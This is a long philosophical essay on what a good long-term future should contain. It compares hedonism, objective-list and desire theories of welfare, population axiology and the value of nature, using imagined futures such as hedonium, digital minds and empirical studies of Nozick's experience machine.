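# What a good future after transformative technology contains: welfare, natural complexity and population ethics

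## The question and the terms it needs

Transformative technology is technology that changes what a civilisation can make at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A civilisation that has it can make new kinds of mind and whole environments, so it faces the question of what the future should contain, which earlier civilisations could mostly leave alone. Some philosophers think the best future holds as much pleasant experience as possible. Others want lives with friendship and knowledge in them, or many different kinds of life, and some think that forests, species and landscapes are worth keeping even if nobody ever experiences them.

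These answers conflict because they require the same resources. A civilisation could use a planet's land, energy and material to build computers that run a vast number of copies of one blissful mind. It could settle human beings there to marry, quarrel, study and build things, though there would be far fewer of them because each needs food, space and company. Or it could leave whatever grows there alone. It could also divide the planet among these uses, but land given to one is unavailable to the others, so the civilisation needs some view of what each use is worth.

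### Intrinsic and instrumental value

A thing has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable for what it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of questions. Helping people in need is good because it satisfies their needs, and satisfying their needs is good perhaps because it pleases them. If we go on to ask why it is good for people to be pleased, at some point the only answer left is that it just is. The thing we have reached at that point has intrinsic value, and everything earlier in the chain gets its value from it.

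A forest can be valuable as a means, as an end, or as both. It has instrumental value because it filters water, holds soil in place and gives pleasure to walkers. A village that needs the water has reason to keep the forest whether or not it is also good for its own sake. But a cheaper means can replace anything that is valuable only as a means, so a civilisation that can build better filters and a convincing simulation of a forest walk may have no reason to keep the forest unless it has intrinsic value.

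Early in the twentieth century, the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing has intrinsic value by imagining it existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. He used the test against the view that only pleasure has intrinsic value. That view implies that a world of pleasure and nothing else is better than a world with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty, and Moore found this absurd. A convinced hedonist does not, so the test is unlikely to change anyone's mind, but it shows exactly where the two sides disagree. The test needs care when the supposed value lies in a pattern. Variety among lives, for example, exists only across a population, so testing whether it has intrinsic value requires imagining a whole population alone.

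Intrinsic value is also different from what is good *for* someone. Health is good for a villain, but one can consistently deny that this makes the world better. Conversely, a landscape might be good without being good for anybody. William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, one of the most comprehensive, includes life, consciousness, friendship, knowledge, adventure and a good reputation, but not wilderness or species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a conspicuous omission, given how many people now claim that such things have intrinsic value, although Frankena might have replied that other items on his list already cover them.

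### Ranking outcomes and deciding what to do

An axiology is a theory that ranks states of affairs as better or worse. In *Population axiology*, a survey of the branch that deals with populations of different sizes, Greaves holds that any plausible ethics contains an axiology, including theories that limit the pursuit of good outcomes. Some of those limits are side-constraints, which forbid certain acts even when they would lead to a better outcome. Others are prerogatives, which allow people to do less than the best, for instance by spending money on their own children when it would do more good elsewhere.

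Utilitarians and deontologists can rank possible worlds the same way by welfare and still disagree sharply about how people should act. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers beings that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do. If such beings already existed, a simple utilitarian, who thinks that people should always produce the most welfare, would have to conclude that humans should hand over everything they have and die out once they are no longer useful. Deontological theories, which rest on duties and rights, usually reject this. Many of them hold that giving away one's own possessions for this purpose would be generous but optional, and that giving away other people's would be wrong.

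MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, takes a middle position, on which the value of outcomes matters alongside other things, such as special obligations to people alive now and limits on the means anyone may use. Some philosophers doubt that overall good exists. MacAskill replies that they will need a substitute for it, since otherwise they cannot say that a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people. This seems right, but it only shows that *some* rankings are unavoidable, and his example is very easy. Ranking bliss against friendship, or either against a forest, is much harder.

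Ranking possible futures does not require choosing one to build. MacAskill thinks that people know so little about the best feasible futures that committing to one vision today would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for viatopia, his term for a society that can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would still have to work out what makes one outcome better than another.

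### Why the theories mostly agree today

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life or an experience goes for the being who has it. Hedonism holds that welfare consists only of pleasant experience minus unpleasant experience. Desire theories hold that it consists in getting what one wants. Objective-list theories hold that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a being whether or not it enjoys or wants them. In practice, people have rarely had to choose between these theories.

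A doctor who cures a child of malaria does not need to know which of these theories is true. The child suffers less, goes back to school, sees her friends and gets something she badly wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that the theories give fairly similar advice about how to help people, because money, education and health are useful for almost everything, and because the objective goods people say they want usually improve their experience as well.

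A sound environment works in much the same way. Clean rivers keep people healthy and fish alive, so a hedonist and a defender of wild rivers can both vote for the same sewage works. They may do so for years without finding out that they disagree about why clean rivers matter.

The agreement covers means and small improvements, but not how good or bad the world is as a whole. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that an environmentalist sees a moral catastrophe in the present loss of species, while someone with a cosmopolitan ethics, which gives people everywhere equal weight, sees one in the millions of children who die each year of easily preventable diseases. They also stress that the agreement depends on how the world happens to be. Human brains tie pleasure to food, company and success, so whoever supplies those things tends to supply pleasure too, but a designer of new minds could remove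 that connection.

### What engineered minds and space settlement change

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. If such a mind were conscious, its makers could copy it exactly and in great numbers, like any other software. Whether a computer can be conscious is an open question. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. They use the term only for computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle, 50% that one will exist by 2050 and 65% that one will exist by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already thought digital minds likely or important. For the ethics of the long-run future, whether such minds are possible matters more than when they might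 arrive, and even someone who put the probability that they are possible at 30% would have reason to ask what they should be like.

Shulman and Bostrom explain why these minds would matter so much for the use of resources. They would need no food and no medicine, and would probably cost much less to keep than a human body and brain. Suppose the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year: it would then buy 120 times as much life. On fast hardware a mind might also fit thousands of subjective years into one calendar year. (It is unclear, as they note, whether an exact copy would be a new person or the same person running twice.)

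Experience itself could also be redesigned. Human pleasure evolved to reward behaviour that led to reproduction, and evolution supplies it sparingly. We enjoy food less once we are full, and most pleasures fade with repetition. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing within moments, while no single meal could improve them nearly as much. An engineer would not face these pressures and might build minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst pains. They offer this last step as speculation, and it rests on a guess about how intensity of feeling relates to strength of motivation.

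Different theories of welfare imply different designs for digital minds. A hedonist wants sustained bliss and doesn't object if the mind contains nothing else. A desire theorist who counts every desire could accept a mind whose only desire is that someone press a particular red button at least once. An objective-list theorist wants minds capable of deep friendship and elaborate achievement, and Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could surpass humans at these as well. People who hold different theories can therefore all favour digital minds but disagree completely about which ones to make, because a mind designed to suit one theory might be nearly worthless under another.

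Settling other star systems would make this disagreement matter more. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies, and they expect early settlement to capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available. A mistake about what to build could then spread very far and be hard to undo.

Space settlement also makes disagreements about preserving nature more important. Defenders of wilderness on Earth mostly ask for part of the land, but some environmentalists, and some people who care above all about preventing suffering, might favour keeping most of the reachable cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. Someone who thinks a planet of flourishing people is better than the barren rock it replaces would think this loses nearly all the value the future could contain.

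### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill approach the question of how much could be at stake through a future that most people would gladly accept. In *Common-sense utopia*, a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, living on Earth or beyond it if they choose. They are wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that does not harm others, and able to choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is an untouched natural paradise. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

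They measure how good a future is on a scale where extinction has the value 0 and a best feasible future has the value 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has the value 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. They argue that Common-sense utopia could fall far below 0.5, for reasons that its inhabitants might never notice.

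One reason is that if value grows in proportion to the number of flourishing lives, a galaxy full of them could be worth billions of times more than a future confined to the solar system. The people in Common-sense utopia would not notice what was missing, because a bigger society need not make any of them better off.

Their idea of welfare could also be wrong. If conscious experience is all that matters, the rich human lives of Common-sense utopia use up resources that could have supported what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. If friendship and achievement matter too, a civilisation that builds happiness machines loses almost all the value it could have had. And if it matters that lives differ from one another, a future of identical lives, each optimised for welfare, could lose nearly all of its value even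 if every life in it went superbly.

These charges contradict one another, and Moorhouse and MacAskill do not say which is correct. They claim that there is often no future that comes out well on most reasonable views. The size of the loss also depends on the view. In one illustrative comparison, they give Common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 on a theory that sets no upper limit to value, and 0.8 on two theories that do. They also argue that most theories with a limit are demanding too, for example because a very small share of suffering in an enormous civilisation can spoil the result.

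This argument conflicts with a strong intuition. If the argument is right, a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than many futures that seem wonderful, even if those futures were certain. Its proponents concede that this is not intuitively obvious. It is reasonable to trust the intuition over the argument, or at least to be unsure. But someone who trusts the intuition has already taken a side on whether value has a limit, and still has to decide between the happiness machines and the rich lives.

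### Three separate questions

Arguments about the future often conflate three separate questions. What makes a life go well? How do lives at different levels of welfare add up to a better or worse outcome? Does anything matter besides how well lives go?

Hedonism, objective-list theories and desire theories are accounts of what makes a single life go well. A population axiology ranks outcomes that contain different numbers of beings at different levels of welfare. The total view, for instance, ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, while a rival view ranks them by the average. As Greaves points out, agreement about a fixed group of people does not settle which view is right. Among outcomes that contain the same thousand people, the two views always give the same ranking, because dividing every total by a thousand does not change their order. The rankings can differ when the number of people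 varies, since adding someone who is happy, but less happy than everyone else, raises the sum and lowers the average.

Welfarism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it, is the view that well-being is the only value. Its opponents may also value variety, the range of different kinds of life or experience that an outcome contains. Or they may value natural complexity, the organised diversity of living and physical systems that arose without design, as ecocentrists do when they hold that species, ecosystems and landscapes have intrinsic value. Work on population axiology mostly sets these other values aside. Greaves describes the usual practice, which is to assume that other values, such as whether people get what they deserve, are the same in all the outcomes being compared. This is a sensible way to study how welfare adds up, but it cannot be used to choose between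 a future with forests and one without, because the other values differ between those futures.

Answering one of these questions leaves the other two open. A hedonist can judge a future by its total or its average pleasure, and an ecocentrist can hold any theory of human welfare. People can therefore reach the same conclusion for unrelated reasons. Two people might both prefer a thousand rich human lives to ten thousand blissful copies of a single mind, one because she thinks friendship is part of welfare, the other because he thinks a second copy of an experience adds little to the first. They would no longer agree if the copies had excellent friendships.

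### The four futures

We can compare the theories by applying them to the same four imagined futures, each of which uses 100 units of resources. The numbers are invented because nobody knows how many resources bliss would take, and different resource requirements could favour different futures. "Pleasure" means the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience across a being's whole life, so at 0 the two cancel out.

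| Future | Who lives in it | Pleasure per being | Other goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform bliss | 10,000 beings of one kind | +10 | None |
| Rich lives | 1,000 people, each of a different kind | +8 | Friendship, knowledge and achievement |
| Vast and modest | 400,000 beings of one kind | +0.2 | None |
| Wild world | 100 people like those in Rich lives, and 100,000 wild animals of 1,000 species (100 of each) | People: +8. Animals: *w*, an unknown number between −0.5 and +0.5 | For the people, the same as in Rich lives |

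The beings in Uniform bliss are easiest to picture as copies of one digital mind. This future resembles what some writers call hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. Vast and modest also contains beings of a single kind with no goods besides pleasure. It differs from Uniform bliss only in how many beings there are and how well each one fares, so people who disagree about which future is better disagree only about how to weigh the number of lives against the welfare in each.

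Supporting each person in Rich lives takes ten times as many resources as supporting a being in Uniform bliss, and each person has slightly less pleasure. The extra resources go into lives that contain friendship, knowledge and achievement, and that differ from one another. Someone who prefers Rich lives may be responding to these goods or to the differences between the lives, and we can't tell which from the preference alone.

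Wild world is the only one of the four with ecosystems that arose without design. If its people need as many resources as those in Rich lives, they take up 10 of the 100 units, and the wild land with its animals takes the other 90. The animals' pleasure is represented by a variable, *w*, because nobody knows whether a typical wild animal enjoys more than it suffers. Its range, from −0.5 to +0.5, allows for either. Using a single *w* for a thousand species is a simplification, because the figure for a long-lived mammal with few young could be quite different from that for a fish whose offspring nearly all die within days.

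## Hedonism: a future measured by pleasure

According to hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count towards welfare. It is the simplest theory of welfare and leads most directly to Uniform bliss. Friendship and knowledge can be good for us only through how they make us feel. If your friends secretly despise you but this never affects how you feel, a hedonist has to accept that you are no worse off than you would be if they were sincere.

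Judging a whole future by its pleasure also requires welfarism (the view that welfare is the only value) and a rule for adding welfare up. Hedonistic utilitarians accept both, and can argue from them to hedonium in a few steps.

### What pleasure is

A warm bath, a good joke and a finished proof are all pleasant, but it is hard to say what they have in common. On one account, they share a feeling of pleasantness that varies in strength, as sounds of every kind vary in loudness. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, looked for such a feeling and found only that we apprehend all these experiences as desirable. His difficulty suggests a different account, on which an experience is pleasant because of the attitude of whoever has it, who at the time likes it, or wants it to continue, for its own sake.

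These accounts can disagree about the same experience. In a comment on *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a meditator describes states of intense physical pleasure that become boring after about ten minutes, though they remain just as intense. The meditator then feels tempted to do something less pleasurable. If pleasure is a felt quality, the state is still as good as it was at the start and leaving it is a mistake, but if pleasure is a matter of liking, the state has become less pleasant because the meditator likes it less.

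The choice of account also affects how we could measure pleasure in minds unlike our own. On the felt-quality account, we would need to know how intense the feeling is at each moment and add this up over time. We judge other people's feelings by their words, their faces and the similarity of their brains to ours, and with other mammals we can at least rely on similar brains and behaviour. A digital mind might offer none of this evidence, and its makers could have built it to report bliss regardless of what it felt, or whether it felt anything.

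The attitude account seems easier to apply, because what a mind likes affects which trades it will make. If it would trade two hours of one experience for one hour of another, the second is about twice as pleasant to it. But such trades give a separate scale for each mind, so we can't use them to compare my strongest liking with yours, let alone with a machine's. Nor can we treat every mind's strongest liking as equal, since a mind capable of only one faint liking would then count as ecstatic.

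The attitude account also limits how simple a blissful mind could be. On that account, something that cannot like or want anything cannot have pleasure, so a designer would have to include whatever machinery liking requires. On the felt-quality account, a much simpler mind might be able to feel pleasure. Scoring the beings in Uniform bliss at +10 and the people in Rich lives at +8 assumes a common scale, which nobody has yet worked out.

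### The argument for hedonium

With a common scale granted, the argument runs as follows:

1. Pleasant experience is the only thing that is good in itself, and unpleasant experience is the only thing that is bad in itself.
2. More pleasure is always better, and in proportion: twice as much is twice as good.
3. It does not matter where or when pleasure occurs, or what kind of being has it.
4. Some arrangement of matter yields more pleasure per unit of resources than any other.
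5. So the best future fills all the available resources with that arrangement.

Suppose each being of some kind requires *c* units of resources and has a lifetime balance of pleasure *p*. A civilisation with 100 units of resources can make 100/*c* of them, so the total pleasure is 100 × *p*/*c*, which depends only on the ratio of pleasure to resources required. In Uniform bliss each being has 10 units of pleasure and requires 0.01 units of resources, so the total is 100,000. In Rich lives each person has 8 and requires 0.1, so the total is 8,000.

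On hedonism, Uniform bliss is therefore 12.5 times as good as Rich lives. It would still be more than six times as good if the people in Rich lives were twice as happy. Their friendships and discoveries add nothing further, because the 8 already includes any pleasure they bring.

Most people partly accept that it doesn't matter where an experience occurs or who has it. We don't think a toothache matters less because it happens in Peru, and we would presumably care about the pain of a visitor from another planet. The claim that value increases in proportion to the amount of pleasure is more contentious. Some defenders of hedonium argue that nothing matters except experiences, so there is no further fact by which one experience could change the value of another. This does not follow, because a total can depend only on experiences without being the sum of their separate values, just as the average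 of a list of numbers depends only on the numbers but isn't their sum. Someone could hold that only experiences matter and also that an exact copy of an experience adds little.

The idea that some arrangement of matter is the most efficient is much safer, but we can infer very little from it about what that arrangement would be like. If doubling a mind's resources more than doubles the pleasure it can have, a hedonist should build a few enormous minds. If it less than doubles the pleasure, the hedonist should build many small ones, down to the smallest that can feel anything. Another commenter on the same essay, a hedonistic utilitarian, expects large minds to be more efficient, and so pictures interconnected minds that grow and have immensely rich experiences. That future would be far more attractive than a single pleasure repeated forever, but the prediction depends entirely on a guess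 about how pleasure scales in minds that nobody has built.

Hedonists have a good reply to the complaint that hedonium would be dull. Repetition bores us, but boredom is unpleasant, so a bored being would not score +10. If someone could stare at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss, a better view would not make the experience any more pleasant. I think this answers the objection about boredom, but it doesn't answer people who think that the person, however blissful, is missing out on something.

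### How much pleasure there could be

Because the reachable universe is so large, small differences in efficiency can have enormous effects. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many human lives its resources could support, starting with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. He assumed it has about 10¹³ stars. Advanced technology might use the energy of each star to run 10⁴² computer operations per second, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. Multiplying the number of stars by the operations per star and dividing by the operations per brain gives 10³⁸ human minds running at once.

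If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that computers can host minds, Bostrom also gives a figure that assumes 10¹⁰ biological humans around an average star. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives. The digital estimate is larger by a factor of 10¹⁵, so the total depends more on whether computers can be conscious than on almost anything else in the calculation.

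Both figures depend on technology that has been outlined but not built, and Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living. He says the exact numbers matter less than the fact that they are huge. The conclusion does not require hedonism. Anyone who values relationships or noble character will also find an enormous loss, as long as they do not count a person's welfare for less because many others exist or because it comes later.

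Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of the possible value, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculates that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

### Pleasure without happy lives

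Bostrom writes as if worthwhile lives and total well-being were much the same thing. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* objects to this. At present, the only way to create more pleasure is to improve the life of a creature that has a past, makes plans and learns. Once engineers can create pleasure in other ways, the most efficient method may involve nothing we would recognise as a life.

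One example in the essay is a man whose girlfriend accepts his marriage proposal. Simulating the whole courtship would take a lot of computation, and a hedonist could get more pleasure from the same resources by running the moment of acceptance over and over. Simulating company could also take a lot of computation, because each mind in a society has to represent all the others, and the computation grows quickly with their number. A designer might get more total pleasure from a great many solitary Robinson Crusoes, even if each were less happy than someone with friends. The pleasure that needs the fewest resources could be that of a butterfly sipping nectar, repeated across the universe.

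One objection is that none of this is possible. Perhaps pleasure requires consciousness, and consciousness requires memory, plans and a sense of oneself over time, so that anything capable of pleasure would have a life rather like ours. The essay argues that, even then, a future measured by pleasure would contain happy lives only by luck. It compares this objection to that of someone who thinks gross domestic product is what fundamentally matters and, when told that it could rise while everyone became miserable, replies that in practice it won't. Anyone who would object if it did must care about something other than GDP.

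I think this is the right test for a hedonist to apply. Someone who would be sorry to see the butterflies win, even if they really had the most pleasure, is not fully a hedonist. Some will conclude that pleasure counts only when it is part of a life, so the butterflies don't win. But they then have to explain what a life adds, and if it adds something good, pleasure is no longer the only good.

Other hedonists will accept the butterflies, but they can still doubt that hedonism is right. The hedonist who imagined the large interconnected minds says he or she would think for a long time before converting the universe to any sort of hedonium, and would not force on other people a future they reject. This caution is reassuring about hedonists, but it doesn't change what hedonism implies.

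### Haydn and the oyster

In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), the philosopher Roger Crisp raises a similar problem within a single life. He imagines a soul waiting in heaven to be born. An angel offers it either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who writes wonderful music, enjoys success and good company, and dies at 77, or the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is mild, like floating drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

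If pleasure is all that matters and its value is proportional to how long it lasts, a long enough life as the oyster must be the better choice. Suppose Haydn has 10 units of pleasure a year and the oyster has a hundredth of a unit. Haydn's total over 77 years is 770, and the oyster passes it after 77,000 years. Most people would still choose to be Haydn, even if the oyster lived for a billion years.

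One reply is to accept the result and blame our resistance to it on our poor grasp of large numbers. When we try to picture a billion years as an oyster, we probably just picture an afternoon and imagine getting tired of it, which the oyster never would. This reply has some merit, but many people's preference for Haydn's life doesn't seem to depend on thinking that the oyster would get bored. They think the oyster's life contains too little, however long it lasts.

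John Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, which gives hedonists another possible reply. Haydn's pleasure in composing might then outrank any amount of warm-bath pleasure. Critics have long asked what Mill means by "higher". If the higher pleasures are just more pleasant, a long enough oyster life will still contain more pleasure than Haydn's. If they are better for some other reason, such as the skill or understanding in them, that reason seems to be a second good besides pleasure. A hedonist can insist that pleasures differ in kind in how pleasant they are, so that no quantity of the lower kind can equal the higher, but must then give up the simple sum that made Uniform bliss worth 100,000.

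The case is less damaging to Uniform bliss than to Vast and modest, where 400,000 beings live at +0.2 and nearly all the value comes from their number. The beings in Uniform bliss have intense pleasure, and more of it than the people in Rich lives. Even if Mill is right about quality, a designer could try to give a mind all of Haydn's experiences without giving it an orchestra, an audience or music that anyone else will hear.

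### The experience machine

Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether that would be enough. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* recounts, he imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, feeling that you were writing a great poem or that someone loved you. Once inside, you would not remember choosing it. In his later version, you choose for the rest of your life, and everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

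Most people say they would refuse to enter the machine. In PhilPapers' 2020 survey of philosophers, *Survey Results*, 77% of the 1,642 who answered this question said they would not enter or leaned that way, 13% said they would, and the rest gave some other answer. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers concede that they perhaps should have asked whether entering is rational, and that they left respondents to fill in the details of the machine. Someone might refuse because he has a duty to a child, while thinking that the machine would be better for himself.

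Widespread refusal is evidence against hedonism but not proof, since people can be wrong about what is good for them. If so many people would give up pleasure to stay in touch with reality, perhaps the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for us in itself. For decades philosophers treated this argument as close to decisive. Hedonists have attacked it by looking for a better explanation of the refusal.

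A digital mind that lives in a simulated world among other conscious minds can have real friends who are fond of it. Nozick's experience machine is an objection to lives that only seem to contain friendship, so it need not apply to digital minds. To someone who would refuse the machine, the beings in Uniform bliss are even worse off than people inside it, because they lack even the experience of having friends.

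### What people choose, and why

One rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing Nozick's choice. He told students to imagine that they had been inside a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose reality when he gave no details of life outside, 13% when they would be in a maximum security prison, and 50% when they would be multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

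The Monaco result is the most striking because anyone who valued contact with reality should have chosen a real life with a millionaire's comforts, yet half the students chose to keep their virtual one. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have known, whether it is virtual or real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds risk aversion as another explanation.

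However, the samples were small, with only 24 students for each version, so the Monaco figure represents twelve people on each side. De Brigard also never asked them Nozick's original question, so it is hard to say how much his reversal changed the answers. The reversal shifted the pull of the status quo toward staying in the machine rather than removing it.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove it. He gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven versions of the choice each. On Nozick's own version, 66 of 79 chose reality. In the version Weijers thought fairest, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently. 55% of 77 students chose the machine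 when asked what would be best for Boris himself, leaving aside his family and society.

The share in favour of the machine thus rose by about 40 percentage points. Weijers (2018) breaks down the increase in a later presentation, *Experience Machine Experiments*. Removing irrelevant details accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and splitting the past evenly between machine and reality for another 12. So status quo bias may explain a good part of the refusal, but on these figures it doesn't explain all of it.

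A majority in favor of the machine also does not show that most people are hedonists. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Boris was offered far more pleasure in the machine. People who value both pleasure and reality could still advise him to take the pleasure, as someone who values both money and free time might accept a very well-paid job with long hours. This explanation also fits the prison case.

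Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and presented it to 81 people online. This time, 73 chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

A hedonist should think that the two lives are equally good, but Rowland did not give his subjects that option. He replies that he also asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, raise a harder problem, which they call the freebie problem. When choosing reality means giving up no pleasure, even someone who is 99% sure of hedonism has a reason to choose it, in case hedonism is wrong. Rowland's result shows that people give reality *some* weight,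 or at least some chance of mattering. To find out how much, an experimenter has to ask them to give up pleasure for it, and then the answers vary a great deal with the wording.

People may value contact with reality partly because their family and friends are there. Weijers asked 140 Americans in an online survey about a machine that offered vastly more enjoyable experiences, including time with improved versions of their favourite people, and 42% said they should accept. He told a different group of 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% said they should accept.

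I think this helps the hedonist less than it might appear to. The machine would have supplied every pleasant experience of family and friends. If people stayed out of it to keep their real family and friends, they cared about something besides how company feels. We can't tell from the survey whether they were thinking of their duties, though Weijers told them to ignore these, or thought that real relationships made their own lives better.

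### Three replies from hedonists

Hedonists also say that we fail to imagine the machine as Nozick describes it. Of the students who refused his original offer, 34% gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as that the machine might break down. Others objected that it seemed scary or unnatural. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unfair to dismiss this objection, because artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Expertise does not seem to help much. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) found failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who preferred reality and 39% of the laypeople.

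The technology itself may put people off. Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill, and the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. But a pill that lifts your mood leaves you with your real friends and activities, so the people who chose it were giving up much less. The result suggests that many people will accept feelings that don't fit their circumstances, but leaves open whether they would accept false circumstances.

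Hedonists can also accept that we care about reality but deny that this shows reality is good in itself. In ordinary life, people who are deceived about their friends or their health usually suffer for it later. A strong dislike of deception therefore protects our pleasure, and we may carry it into an imaginary case where deception does no harm. Matthew Silverstein has argued for the stronger claim that the desire for pleasure lies behind the formation of all our desires. This is hard to reconcile with people knowingly choosing a less pleasant life, unless we assume they have a hidden motive. The weaker claim avoids that assumption because it can explain their choice as a habit of avoiding deception, even when deception would do no harm.

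But pleasure also evolved as an aid to reproduction, and hedonists do not infer that it is good only as a means to that. They need a reason to trust our attachment to pleasure while explaining away our attachment to truth. They usually say that we know pleasure is good simply by feeling it, whereas we have to judge the goodness of contact with reality from outside. The dispute seems to me to depend on whether that difference is real, which no survey will settle.

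One experiment comes closer to the choice a civilisation would face. K. Inglis (2021) described a machine that produces a constant high, like heroin, with no simulated world, and asked students at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being plugged into one. Only 5.3% agreed that this was a good future that we should want to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that moral feelings may have affected the answers, and that some students may have found the scene boring or disgusting. Moral feelings would be a distraction if the question were only what is good for each being, but they are harder to set aside when judging the future as a whole, which is what Inglis asked the students to do. The students would probably reject Uniform bliss as well, but we can't tell from their answers whether they objected to the lack of friendship and achievement or just disliked the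 thought of everyone feeling the same thing.

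## Objective lists and desires: a future measured by what lives contain

Anyone who thinks the beings in Uniform bliss are missing out needs to say what they lack. Objective-list theorists can point to friendship and knowledge, which they count among the things that are good for a being. They usually count pleasure too, so they agree with hedonists that bliss is good but think other things are good as well.

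Derek Parfit gave objective list theory its name in 1984, and it now has more support among philosophers than any rival. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 53% of respondents to a question about well-being accepted or leaned toward an objective list. Desire theories got 19%, hedonism and other views on which only experience counts got 13%, and other answers got 20%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because people could choose several answers.) Just under 1,000 philosophers answered this question, and most had volunteered for extra questions, so they may not be typical. The survey also had no question about what they would put on the list.

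### What goes on the list

Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, gives nearly the same five, with loving relationships instead of friendship. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

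Hooker and Fletcher both test whether something belongs on the list by comparing two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of it. If a life with more achievement seems better for the person living it, and nothing else explains why, achievement probably belongs on the list. Hedonists will say the extra pleasure explains it. Hooker answers with people who achieve something important but never find out, and so get no pleasure from knowing about it.

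The test leaves room for disagreement. Hooker leaves out living a morally good life, because we feel sorry for people who have no friends or who know nothing important, but not for people who behave badly. He points out that blame need not block sympathy, since we can blame someone we love and still feel sorry for them. Fletcher includes virtue and suggests leaving out knowledge. He thinks that when knowledge seems good for someone, this may be because she has achieved an aim or used her mind well, in which case listing knowledge separately would count the same good twice.

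A list of things that are good for people doesn't explain why they are good. Fletcher illustrates the difference between listing and explaining by contrasting the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, with the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them. Perfectionism is an explanatory theory. It holds that things are good for a being when they develop or exercise the capacities central to its nature. Human beings reason and live together, so on this view knowledge and friendship are good for them. Aristotle offered both a list and such an explanation.

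Perfectionism becomes much less helpful when a designer can choose a being's nature. A mind built to feel bliss and do nothing else is a perfect example of its kind. A perfectionist can reply that some natures are better than others, but comparing natures requires a standard that doesn't come from the being's own nature. That standard might be a view about which capacities are worth having, which looks a lot like another objective list.

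### Arbitrary lists and unwanted goods

An objective list can look arbitrary if nothing explains why its items are good for us. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* criticizes the whole category as an "everything else bin" for theories that fit nowhere else. Fletcher replies that every explanation stops somewhere. Hedonists can't give an informative reason why pleasure is good for us, nor can desire theorists say why getting what we want is. He regards hedonism as a list with one item.

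This is a good answer to the charge that lists are uniquely arbitrary, but longer lists do raise an extra question. Someone who counts six things rather than pleasure alone must also say how much friendship is worth a year of bliss, and Fletcher leaves this open. All six might contribute equally, or some might be so important that no life could be good without them, however much it contained of the others. Depending on the answer, uniform bliss could rate very well or very badly.

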